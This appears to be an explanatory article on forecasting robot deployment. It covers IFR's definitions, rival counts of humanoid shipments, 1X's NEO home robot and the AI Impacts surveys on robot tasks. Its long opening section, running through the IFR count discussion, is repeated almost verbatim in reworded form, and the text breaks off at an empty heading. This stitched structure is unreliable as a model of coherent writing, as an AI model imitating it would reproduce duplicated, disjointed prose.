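# Forecasting when robots will be deployed in homes, care and industry, 2025 to 2040

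## What counts as a deployed robot

Forecasts of robot deployment estimate when robots will do a given kind of physical work and how many will be doing it by a given year. Robot makers, banks and market researchers publish them, and academics collect them in surveys. Forecasters have a long history of predicting robots too early. Forecasts of AI software have lately been too late more often than too early, and since AI software now controls many robots, it isn't obvious which record should guide an estimate for 2030 or 2040. The terms need to be defined first, because forecasters often mean different things by "robot" and very different things by "deployed".

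### Kinds of robot

ISO, the international standards body, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves around, handles things or positions them. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association that has compiled robot statistics for three decades, starts from that definition and then sorts the machines by the rules in its *Definition Service Robots 2026*.

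An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm with three or more axes of movement that does automated work in an industrial setting. It is usually bolted in place. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, which brought the number in operation to 5 million, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

Service robots do useful tasks for people or equipment outside that category. Professional service robots, such as delivery carts in warehouses, floor scrubbers in public buildings and fire-fighting machines, need a trained operator. People can use consumer robots without training, and most of these robots are household appliances that do one chore, such as vacuuming a floor or mowing a lawn. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots and almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service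 Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Medical robots form a separate category.

Some of IFR's classification rules matter for forecasting. If a supplier mounts an arm on a mobile platform, IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot, so one machine is counted as two robots. IFR excludes self-driving taxis because it treats them as cars. An arm that a person steers from a distance is strictly a "robotic device", not a robot, but IFR includes such devices in its home-care statistics, in a class that also covers robotic wheelchairs and walkers. A forecast that "care robots" will reach a million homes could therefore be met by robotic wheelchairs alone.

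Humanoids are robots with a roughly human body plan. They can belong to any of these categories, since the same machine might work in a car plant, a shop or a kitchen. They are attractive because buildings and tools already fit the human body, so in principle nobody has to rebuild the workplace around them. There are very few humanoids so far.

A robot's appearance reveals little about what controls it. In the oldest method, an engineer programs the movements and the robot repeats them, which works well as long as every part arrives in the same place. A newer method uses a learned robot policy, a program trained on many examples to turn camera images and instructions into movements. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is such a policy built on a model already trained on images and text. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely for all or part of a task, often with a virtual-reality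 headset.

A single robot may use all of these in one afternoon, and someone watching a video can't easily tell which it is using. Wang (2026), in *Humanoid robot production surges*, expects humanoids at work in the near term to be mostly semi-autonomous, with fixed rules or a human operator taking over for certain tasks. Wang, an analyst at the market-research firm Interact Analysis, also thinks teleoperated humanoids will find paying customers before autonomous ones do, in hazardous jobs and where an operator in one region costs much less than a worker in another. Teleoperation moves human labour elsewhere rather than replacing it, so the distinction between teleoperated and autonomous robots matters a lot when forecasting effects on employment.

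### Five events that forecasts run together

When someone predicts that robots will "arrive" in homes or hospitals by some year, they could have any of the following in mind:

1. A laboratory demonstration. The robot does the task at least once, in conditions its developers chose.
2. A product on sale. A customer can place an order.
3. A shipment. The maker sends a robot to a buyer, who may or may not put it to use.
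4. Unattended useful work. The robot regularly does the job its owner bought it for, with nobody steering it.
5. Wide use. A large share of the homes or workplaces that could use such a robot have one working.

For the purposes of most forecasts, a robot is deployed when it is regularly used for the job its owner bought it to do, outside a test or demonstration. A robot that washes dishes every evening while controlled by a remote operator is therefore deployed, even though it does no unattended work.

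NEO, 1X's soft-bodied home humanoid, shows how far apart the five can be. In July 2026, 1X demonstrated new hands for the robot, each with 25 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), compared with 27 for a human hand. NEO screwed in a light bulb, built with Lego and picked grapes. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, cites a *WIRED* interview as saying that engineers had programmed some of those motions beforehand or steered them live. The demonstration was therefore good evidence about the hands but much weaker evidence about the software.

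1X took pre-orders for its household humanoid and promised the first deliveries for 2026. The price was $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026). A forecast that a humanoid for household chores would be on sale by 2026 would have come true well before any customer received one.

Shipment came more slowly. 1X began full production at a factory in Hayward, California, and planned to reach private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. The factory's target was 10,000 robots in its first year. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that the robots coming off the line were going first to 1X's own research laboratory and its internal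 home-testing programme. A robot in that programme may well be standing in a house, but no customer has bought it, so it belongs in a count of robots produced but not in a count of robots shipped to buyers.

The disputed question is whether NEO does useful work unattended. 1X promised that from the first day the robot would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights. According to The Robot Report, the owner can book a 1X teleoperator for a chore NEO doesn't know, and the robot collects an example to learn from while the chore gets done. So 1X's own plan is for NEO to do some chores by itself and for a person to do others by controlling it remotely.

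1X has since argued that the first part is growing quickly because a learned "world model" lets NEO generate its own actions in unfamiliar situations. The company says this software gives the robot a human-like understanding of its surroundings. But in July, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that the hardware still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. In October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), described a robot already on sale for $20,000 that was controlled by an operator in a VR headset. Measuring the share of chores NEO finishes with nobody connected, over months in customers' homes, would settle the dispute.

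As for wide use, the factory's target of 10,000 robots equals about 0.03% of the consumer robots that suppliers sold in 2025.

### The forecaster's vocabulary

A resolution criterion is the written rule for deciding whether a forecast came true. The forecast "Robots will be doing housework by 2030" has none, and robot vacuum cleaners arguably met it years ago. A usable version would specify the event, the kind of robot, the number, the date and the person or organisation whose count settles it.

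A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases, and the reference class is the set of cases the forecaster treats as comparable. People tend to argue about the base rate when they actually disagree about the reference class. The growth rate for 2025, for example, depends on which robots are counted. Installations of industrial robots rose 11%, sales of professional service robots 24% and sales of consumer robots 37%. Humanoid shipments rose 508% to around 18,000, according to figures from the market researcher International Data Corporation (IDC) reported by CGTN (2026).

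If yearly shipments grew from those 18,000 humanoids at the industrial robots' rate for ten years, makers would ship about 51,000 in 2035. At the consumer robots' rate, they would ship about 420,000. At the humanoids' own growth rate, they would ship some 900 million a year after only six years, which is implausible. A single year is too little to build a base rate on, and a serious forecaster would use decades of data, but would still have to judge whether a humanoid is more like a welding arm or a vacuum cleaner.

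Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot body. Human-level embodied intelligence can mean a robot system that can do nearly any physical job an ordinary person can learn, at similar speed and reliability. The definition allows the robot to be trained for each job, as a new employee would be. It excludes a machine that excels at only one task, and a robot that folds shirts well but takes ten minutes on each. It also excludes teleoperated robots, because they rely on the operator's skill.

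This definition sets no maximum price or minimum number of robots, so a dozen such robots could meet it even if they were all too expensive to sell. Tens of millions of robots can also enter homes each year without bringing the milestone closer, as robot vacuums do now.

### Rival counts of humanoids

Unattended work is hard to measure, but even published figures for the number of humanoids shipped in 2025 differ widely. IFR puts the number at about 7,000 and IDC at 18,000. The research firm Omdia puts it at 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Interact Analysis gives a figure of more than 20,000, but it counts robots produced rather than shipped.

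Shipment counts for the first half of 2026 also disagree. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports totals from Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint Research, along with a much larger one from the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese industry group. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives IDC's figure, which falls in between. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) breaks down the lowest total by maker, and Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) gives Counterpoint's count up to the end of September.

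The table below lists these alongside figures for the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, both Chinese. The column for other makers is each total minus those two makers' figures.

| Period | Counter | Humanoids | AgiBot | Unitree | Other makers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | IFR | about 7,000 | – | – | – | IFR |
| 2025 | Omdia | about 13,000 | 5,168 | 4,200 | about 3,600 | TechNode |
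| 2025 | IDC | about 18,000 | about 5,200 | fewer than AgiBot | at least 7,600 | CGTN |
| 2025 | Interact Analysis (produced) | over 20,000 | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | about 9,000 | Wang |
| Jan–June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 | TechNode |
| Jan–June 2026 | Counterpoint | over 22,000 | – | – | – | ChinaTechNews |
| Jan–June 2026 | IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,000 | Koetsier |
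| Jan–June 2026 | Chinese alliance (Chinese makers only) | over 30,000 | – | – | – | ChinaTechNews |
| Jan–Sept 2026 | Counterpoint | over 38,000 | – | – | – | Infox.ru |

IFR's low count of 7,000 is the easiest to explain because IFR documents its rules. It includes only humanoids taller than 140 cm that suppliers intend for commercial and professional use beyond research and entertainment. It excludes consumer and military machines, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026).

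The height rule alone could exclude thousands of robots. IDC counted only 1,300 of AgiBot's 5,200 humanoids as full-size, so if IDC's cutoff for full-size is near 140 cm, the rule would exclude about three quarters of the leading maker's output. IFR's *Humanoid Robot Survey*, the form that suppliers fill in, accepts robots with legs or wheels, so wheels do not explain IFR's low count.

On the same form, suppliers report installations, meaning the start of productive operation at the customer's site, and may give shipment data only where that isn't possible. In principle, this is stricter than a shipment count. Reporting is voluntary, and IFR tells the makers it invites that its statistics will help with marketing and with investors. The service-robot report that includes the humanoid figure draws on 238 suppliers, and IFR does not scale the result up to the whole industry, so a maker that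 doesn't answer may be missing from the count.

Even these careful rules don't fit well with what IFR says about the robots. The form specifies autonomous operation with no remote control, but according to the press release, current humanoid applications often require teleoperation. The 7,000 were meant for uses beyond research, yet IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work. Their buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI models. I suspect the official count includes many robots because of their intended use rather than their actual use.

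## What counts as a deployed robot

Forecasts of robot deployment are estimates of when robots will do a given kind of physical work and how many will be doing it by a given year. Robot makers, banks and market researchers publish them, and academics collect them in surveys. Robotics forecasters have a long history of predicting dates that were too early, while forecasters of AI software have recently been more likely to expect advances too late. AI software now controls many robots, so it isn't obvious which record should guide an estimate for 2030 or 2040. Before weighing these records, readers need to know that people who forecast robots often mean different things by "robot" and very different things by "deployed".

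### Kinds of robot

ISO, the international standards body, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves around, handles things or positions them. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association that has compiled robot statistics for three decades, starts from that definition and classifies robots by the rules in its *Definition Service Robots 2026*.

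An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm with three or more axes of movement that does automated work in an industrial setting. It is usually bolted to one spot. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, which brought the number in operation to 5 million, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

Service robots do useful tasks for people or equipment outside industrial automation. Professional service robots, such as delivery carts in warehouses, floor scrubbers in public buildings and fire-fighting machines, need a trained operator. Anyone can use consumer robots without training, and most of them are household appliances that do one chore, such as vacuuming a floor or mowing a lawn. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots and almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service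 Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Medical robots form a separate category.

Some of IFR's classification rules matter to forecasters. If a supplier mounts an arm on a mobile platform, IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot, so one machine adds two robots to the totals. IFR excludes self-driving taxis because it treats them as part of the car industry. It defines an arm that a person controls remotely as a "robotic device", not a robot, but includes such devices in its statistics on care at home, along with robotic wheelchairs and walkers. Under these rules, a forecast that "care robots" will reach a million homes could come true through robotic wheelchairs alone.

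Humanoids are robots shaped roughly like people. They can fall into any of these categories, since the same machine might work in a car plant, a shop or a kitchen. There are very few so far, but they are attractive because buildings and tools already fit the human body, so in principle workplaces don't have to be rebuilt for them.

A robot's appearance reveals little about how it is controlled. In the oldest method, an engineer programs the movements and the robot repeats them, which works well as long as every part arrives in the same place. A newer method uses a learned robot policy, a program trained on many examples to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Developers call such a policy a vision-language-action model, or VLA, when they build it on a model already trained on images and text. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely for all or part of a task,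 often through a virtual-reality headset.

A single robot may use all of these control methods in one afternoon, and someone watching a video can't easily tell which one it is using. In *Humanoid robot production surges*, Wang (2026), an analyst at the market-research firm Interact Analysis, expects humanoids at work in the near term to be mostly semi-autonomous, with fixed rules or a human operator taking over for certain tasks. Wang also expects teleoperation to bring the first truly commercial deployments, in hazardous jobs and where an operator in one region costs much less than a worker in another. Teleoperation moves human labour elsewhere rather than replacing it, so the distinction between teleoperation and autonomy matters a lot when forecasting effects on employment.

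### Five events that forecasts run together

When someone predicts that robots will "arrive" in homes or hospitals by some year, they could have any of the following in mind:

1. A laboratory demonstration. The robot does the task at least once, in conditions its developers chose.
2. A product on sale. A customer can place an order.
3. A shipment. The maker sends a robot to a buyer, who may or may not put it to use.
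4. Unattended useful work. The robot regularly does the job its owner bought it for, with nobody steering it.
5. Wide use. A large share of the homes or workplaces that could use such a robot have one working.

In the sense that matters for most forecasts, a robot is deployed when it is regularly used for the job its owner bought it to do, outside a test or demonstration. A robot that washes dishes every evening therefore counts as deployed even if a remote operator controls it.

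NEO, a soft-bodied home humanoid from the company 1X, shows how widely the five can differ. In July 2026, 1X demonstrated new hands with 25 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), compared with 27 for a human hand. NEO screwed in a light bulb, built with Lego and picked grapes. Engineers had programmed some of these motions beforehand or steered them live, according to a *WIRED* interview cited in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The demonstration was good evidence about the hands but much weaker evidence about the software.

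1X took pre-orders for its household humanoid well before any customer had one, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. The price was $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). A forecast that a humanoid for household chores would be on sale by 2026 would have come true before any customer had received one.

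Shipment came more slowly. 1X began full production at a factory in Hayward, California, and planned to reach private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. The factory's target was 10,000 robots in its first year. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* adds that the robots were going first to 1X's research laboratory and its internal home-testing programme. A robot in that programme may well be in a house, but no customer has bought it, so it should be left out of a count of robots shipped to buyers, even though a count of robots produced would include it.

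It is disputed whether NEO does useful work unattended. 1X promised that from the first day the robot would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights. According to The Robot Report, the owner can book a 1X teleoperator for a chore NEO doesn't know, and the robot collects an example to learn from while the teleoperator gets it done. 1X therefore plans for NEO to do some chores itself and for a person to do others through it.

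1X argues that NEO does a growing share of its work without an operator, because a learned "world model" (software that 1X says gives the robot a human-like understanding of its surroundings) lets it generate its own actions in all sorts of situations. But Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged in July that the hardware still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. In October the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), described a robot already on sale for $20,000 that worked under an operator in a VR headset. The share of chores NEO finishes with nobody connected, measured over months in customers' homes, would settle the dispute.

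If the factory meets its target, its ten thousand robots would still fall short of wide use, since they would equal only about 0.03% of the consumer robots that suppliers sold in 2025.

### The forecaster's vocabulary

A resolution criterion is the written rule for deciding whether a forecast came true. The forecast "Robots will be doing housework by 2030" has no such rule and, if read generously, came true years ago with robot vacuum cleaners. A usable version would name the event, the kind of robot, the number, the date and the organisation whose count settles it.

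A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases, and the reference class is the set of cases the forecaster treats as comparable. People who argue about the base rate tend to disagree about the reference class. For example, the growth rate for 2025 depends on which robots are counted. Installations of industrial robots rose 11%, sales of professional service robots 24% and sales of consumer robots 37%. Humanoid shipments rose 508% to around 18,000, according to International Data Corporation (IDC), a market researcher cited by CGTN (2026).

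If yearly shipments grew from those 18,000 humanoids in 2025 at the industrial robots' rate, makers would ship about 51,000 humanoids in 2035. At the consumer robots' rate, they would ship about 420,000. At the humanoids' own rate, they would ship some 900 million a year after only six years, which is not believable. A single year of data is too little for a base rate, and a serious forecaster would use decades. But more data would not settle whether humanoids are more like industrial robots, such as welding arms, or consumer robots, such as vacuum cleaners.

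Another definition concerns robots' skill rather than their number. Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot body. Human-level embodied intelligence can mean a robot system's ability to do nearly any physical job an ordinary person can learn, at similar speed and reliability. "Can learn" allows for training, as with a new employee. "Nearly any" excludes a machine that excels at only one task, and the condition on speed and reliability excludes a robot that folds shirts well but takes ten minutes on each. A teleoperated robot doesn't qualify either, because the skill is its operator's.

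This definition sets no price or quantity, so a dozen such robots could meet the milestone even if all of them were too expensive to sell. Robot vacuums don't meet it, although tens of millions of them enter homes every year.

### Rival counts of humanoids

Unattended work is hard to measure, and even counts of humanoids shipped in a past year vary widely. Published shipment figures for 2025 range from about 7,000 (IFR) to 18,000 (IDC). The research firm Omdia puts the number at 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Interact Analysis gives more than 20,000, but it counts robots produced rather than shipped.

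Counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 also disagree. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) sets the totals from Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint Research beside a much larger one from a Chinese industry group, the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives IDC's figure, which falls in between. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) breaks down the lowest total by maker, and Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) gives Counterpoint's count up to the end of September.

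The table shows these alongside the figures for the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, both Chinese. The column for other makers is each total minus those two figures.

| Period | Counter | Humanoids | AgiBot | Unitree | Other makers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | IFR | about 7,000 | – | – | – | IFR |
| 2025 | Omdia | about 13,000 | 5,168 | 4,200 | about 3,600 | TechNode |
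| 2025 | IDC | about 18,000 | about 5,200 | fewer than AgiBot | at least 7,600 | CGTN |
| 2025 | Interact Analysis (produced) | over 20,000 | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | about 9,000 | Wang |
| Jan–June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 | TechNode |
| Jan–June 2026 | Counterpoint | over 22,000 | – | – | – | ChinaTechNews |
| Jan–June 2026 | IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,000 | Koetsier |
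| Jan–June 2026 | Chinese alliance (Chinese makers only) | over 30,000 | – | – | – | ChinaTechNews |
| Jan–Sept 2026 | Counterpoint | over 38,000 | – | – | – | Infox.ru |

IFR's low number is the easiest to explain because IFR documents its rules. Its count of 7,000 includes only humanoids taller than 140 cm that suppliers intend for commercial and professional use beyond research and entertainment. It excludes consumer and military machines, as Reuters noted in *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026).

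The height rule alone could exclude thousands of robots. IDC counted 5,200 AgiBot humanoids, of which only 1,300 were full-size. If IDC's cutoff for full-size is near 140 cm, the rule would exclude about three quarters of the leading maker's output. IFR's *Humanoid Robot Survey*, the form that suppliers fill in, covers robots with legs or wheels, so wheels do not explain IFR's low count.

On the same form, suppliers are supposed to report installations, meaning the start of productive operation at the customer's site, and to report shipments only if they can't report installations. On paper, this is stricter than counting shipments. But reporting is voluntary. IFR invites makers to take part and tells them that its statistics will help with marketing and investors. The service-robot report with the humanoid figure draws on 238 suppliers. IFR doesn't scale the result up to the whole industry,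 so a maker that doesn't answer may be missing from the count.

Even these careful rules are hard to reconcile with what IFR says about the robots. The form specifies autonomous operation with no remote control, but IFR acknowledges in its press release that current humanoid applications often require teleoperation. Suppliers intended the 7,000 for uses beyond research, but IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work. Their buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for improving AI models.

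The gap between Omdia and IDC is harder to explain. IDC's 2025 data cover full-size walking robots, smaller walking models popular in education and entertainment, and wheeled humanoids, as IT Brief UK reported, and its 2026 scheme keeps size and mode of action as categories. Omdia's lower total probably doesn't come from leaving out all small or wheeled machines, because Omdia credits AgiBot with almost exactly as many robots as IDC does, and AgiBot's range includes half-size and wheeled models, according to Shanghai Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Most of the difference is in the count for all other companies, which is about 3,600 robots at Omdia and at least 7,600 at IDC. Omdia may track fewer small companies or exclude what those companies sell. Its figure also dates from early January 2026, when 13,000 was still its forecast for the year. Neither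 firm has confirmed any of these possible explanations.

The pattern repeats in 2026. IDC's total is almost 6,000 robots higher than Smart Analytics Global's, but its combined count for AgiBot and Unitree is slightly lower, so the whole gap comes from smaller makers. The Chinese alliance's figure is higher still. It counts 30,000 or more robots for China's industry, while IDC attributes about 23,700, or 95% of its total, to Chinese makers. ChinaTechNews reports the alliance's number without explaining how robots were counted, so any explanation for the difference is a guess. An industry group benefits from a large number, which is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the number is inflated.

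Makers' own reports also need to be checked against other counts. Unitree announced more than 5,500 humanoids for 2025, while Omdia put its total at 4,200 and IDC ranked it behind AgiBot's 5,200. But Interact Analysis's combined figure for the two companies exceeds 11,000, which fits Unitree's own figure better.

Shipment counts differ just as much on where the robots go. IDC reports that about 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to labs, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres. In TechNode's account of the 19,100 count, more than 70% went to industrial and commercial uses. A humanoid that greets visitors at a trade fair may be classed as an exhibit in one scheme and a commercial robot in the other, but this explanation appears in neither account.

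Interact Analysis is the most sceptical. It estimates that only about 10% of 2025 production, some 2,000 robots, went into real-world applications, and that most of those projects were small trials. Bieller likewise describes pilots in the car industry with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots per company. But Infox.ru reports that robots from the Chinese maker Galbot have moved from a pilot to regular operation in pharmacies, in a project with the delivery company Meituan. A shipment count would not show that change, since the robots had already shipped.

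### One forecast, several verdicts

Whether a robot forecast proves right can depend on whose count is used and what is counted. A December 2024 forecast that more than 10,000 humanoid robots would be sold worldwide in 2025 would have been right by Omdia's and IDC's counts but wrong by IFR's. If the threshold had been 15,000, the forecast would have been right only by IDC's count. If the forecast had been for more than 10,000 robots in real-world applications, it would have been too high by a factor of five according to Interact Analysis, which counted a tenfold rise in production that year.

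The measured accuracy of real forecasts also depends on whose count is used. Bank of America estimates that makers will ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Reuters. By Counterpoint's count, they would need to ship about 52,000 in the last three months of the year to reach that total, more than three times the 16,000 they shipped in the previous three months. The estimate looks too high by that count, but using a different total in January could make the miss larger or smaller.

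A forecaster can avoid most of this by stating in the resolution criterion whose count will be used, as in "IFR will report that at least 100,000 humanoids taller than 140 cm were sold in 2030." Growth forecasts are harder to fix because IFR's sample of suppliers changes every year, and IFR strongly discourages comparing one edition of its report with another.

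## How expert surveys and forecasting panels produce dates for robots

An expert survey turns the opinions of hundreds or thousands of people into a single year. Its organisers decide whom to ask, how to describe the event, whether to request a year or a probability, and how to combine the answers. In one survey, changing the form of the question moved the date by 17 years, and asking about "every occupation" instead of "every task" moved it by almost 70.

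### Who answers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the largest surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, using nearly the same questionnaire each time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the other two. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from the same two conferences. In 2023, the group invited authors from six conferences and journals, paid them $50 each and received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working email addresses.

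Despite the low response rates, enthusiasts don't seem to have dominated the 2023 survey. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would outperform people at everything. This also means that most of the dates come from people who haven't studied the question closely. Each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks, which left around 250 estimates per task.

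Limited evidence suggests that roboticists and AI researchers give similar dates for when machines will outperform people. Grace and colleagues (2017) cite a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked both groups an almost identical question on this. The median date was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among AI experts. Region of study made far more difference. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform people in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. Walsh asked about machines in general, though, so the roboticists may still have had different views on specific tasks such as laundry.

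The distinction between the two fields also matters less than it used to. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a large pretrained model of the kind machine-learning researchers study.

### How three answers become one year

For each event, AI Impacts asks half the respondents how many years it will take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that the event is feasible. It asks the other half how likely the event is to be feasible after fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person gives three points on a curve of probability over time, which starts at zero today and rises towards 100%.

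The team then fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averages the curves. If F₁(t) to Fₙ(t) are the probabilities that n respondents give for the event happening by year t, the pooled forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Averaging people's probabilities for each year can give a different date from taking the median of their dates. Suppose three people reach even odds in 2030, 2040 and 2150. The median date is 2040, but if their probabilities for 2040 are 85%, 50% and 3%, the average is only 46%, so the pooled date is later than 2040. The result therefore depends on how sceptical the sceptics are, as well as how many there are. In 2023 the team entered "never" as 100 million years, which keeps that person's probability near zero for any date a reader might care about.

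The two ways of asking produce different curves, though logically they should produce the same one. In 2023, the answers of respondents who supplied years implied a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task after 17 years, in 2040. The answers of those who supplied probabilities implied the same chance after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups. Grace and colleagues (2017) had found the same kind of split. They saw no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which form is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

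The effect is less consistent for individual tasks. A 2023 post by a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, compared the two forms of question for ten tasks from the first survey. Asking for a probability rather than a year gave later forecasts for five tasks, the same for three and earlier ones for two. One of the five was composing a top-40 song. When respondents were asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was ten years away, but when they were asked for the chance within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%.

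### Laundry, LEGO and a 5 km race

Three of the tasks on the AI Impacts list need a robot body and have been there since 2016. The first is to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The second is to assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions, using hardware not built specially for the task. The third is for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets.

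The 2016 columns below give the median answers of respondents who supplied years, converted to calendar dates. The 2019 figures come from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 about some of the same tasks.

| Task | 10% chance (2016 survey) | 50% chance (2016 survey) | 90% chance (2016 survey) | Median chance by 2029 (2019 survey) | 50% chance (2023 survey) |
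|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2018 | late 2021 | 2026 | 55% | by 2033 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | 58% | by 2033 |
| Win a 5 km race | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | – | by 2033 |

The 2019 numbers are based on 16 answers for laundry and 22 for LEGO. Respondents disagreed widely, and their estimates for laundry within ten years ranged from 10% to 100%.

The two published checks of the 2016 forecasts, the Rethink Priorities post and a table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, date from around 2023. Both marked all three tasks as not yet achieved. Those verdicts are too old to apply to the robots of late 2026, so it is worth working out what a robot would have to do to pass today.

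The laundry task has a speed condition, so most folding videos can't show that a robot has met it unless someone has timed a shop assistant on the same pile. The wording doesn't specify which garments, so people would disagree about whether a robot that could fold only T-shirts qualifies. Asterisk shortens the task to folding "as well as the best humans". A robot could easily meet the survey's standard but not this one.

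The LEGO task has no time limit, so a robot could take a month to build one set and still pass, provided it could also build every other set. 1X's NEO built with LEGO in July 2026 but didn't pass, because nobody showed that it could follow the instructions for whichever set it was given.

The 5 km race is the easiest to judge and the least informative about work. A robot that ran a half-marathon faster than the human record would almost settle the question, though the best runners keep a faster pace over 5 km. The robot doesn't need hands, and the wording doesn't rule out a remote operator.

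Respondents were forecasting when each task would be "feasible". AI Impacts defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so a task can be feasible before any robot has done it. The Rethink Priorities scorer instead asked whether anyone had publicly done each task by February 2023, which he admitted was conservative.

By that test the 2016 respondents did reasonably well. They had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be achieved by then, and 10 were. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened (1 or 0), was 0.21. A perfect score is zero, and theirs was modestly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. Making all their timelines 50% longer would have worsened the score to 0.26, so they weren't too optimistic on every kind of task. They were too optimistic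 mainly about robotics and game playing, while text generation and coding arrived faster than they expected.

However, that score hardly tests the robot forecasts. Under the scorer's method, laundry had a 50% chance of having happened and hadn't, which added 0.5² = 0.25 to the total before averaging. LEGO and the race had a 10% chance and added 0.01 each. The 2016 robot forecasts are only now becoming testable, because the 50% dates for LEGO and the race and the 90% date for laundry all fall in 2026.

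Between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Among respondents who supplied years, the forecasts for laundry and LEGO each changed by less than a year, and neither change was statistically significant. The forecast for the race moved about three and a half years earlier, but the same table has more than thirty comparisons, so one or two will look significant by chance. Researchers seem to have treated better chatbots as evidence about intelligence in general, but to have seen almost no evidence in them about when robots will fold laundry.

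In 2023, AI Impacts added a harder physical task, installing the electrical wiring in a new home from a one-sentence description. Six tasks had a 50% date beyond 2033, and this was the only physical one. The other five were intellectual, such as writing a publishable machine-learning paper or solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics.

### Every task against every occupation

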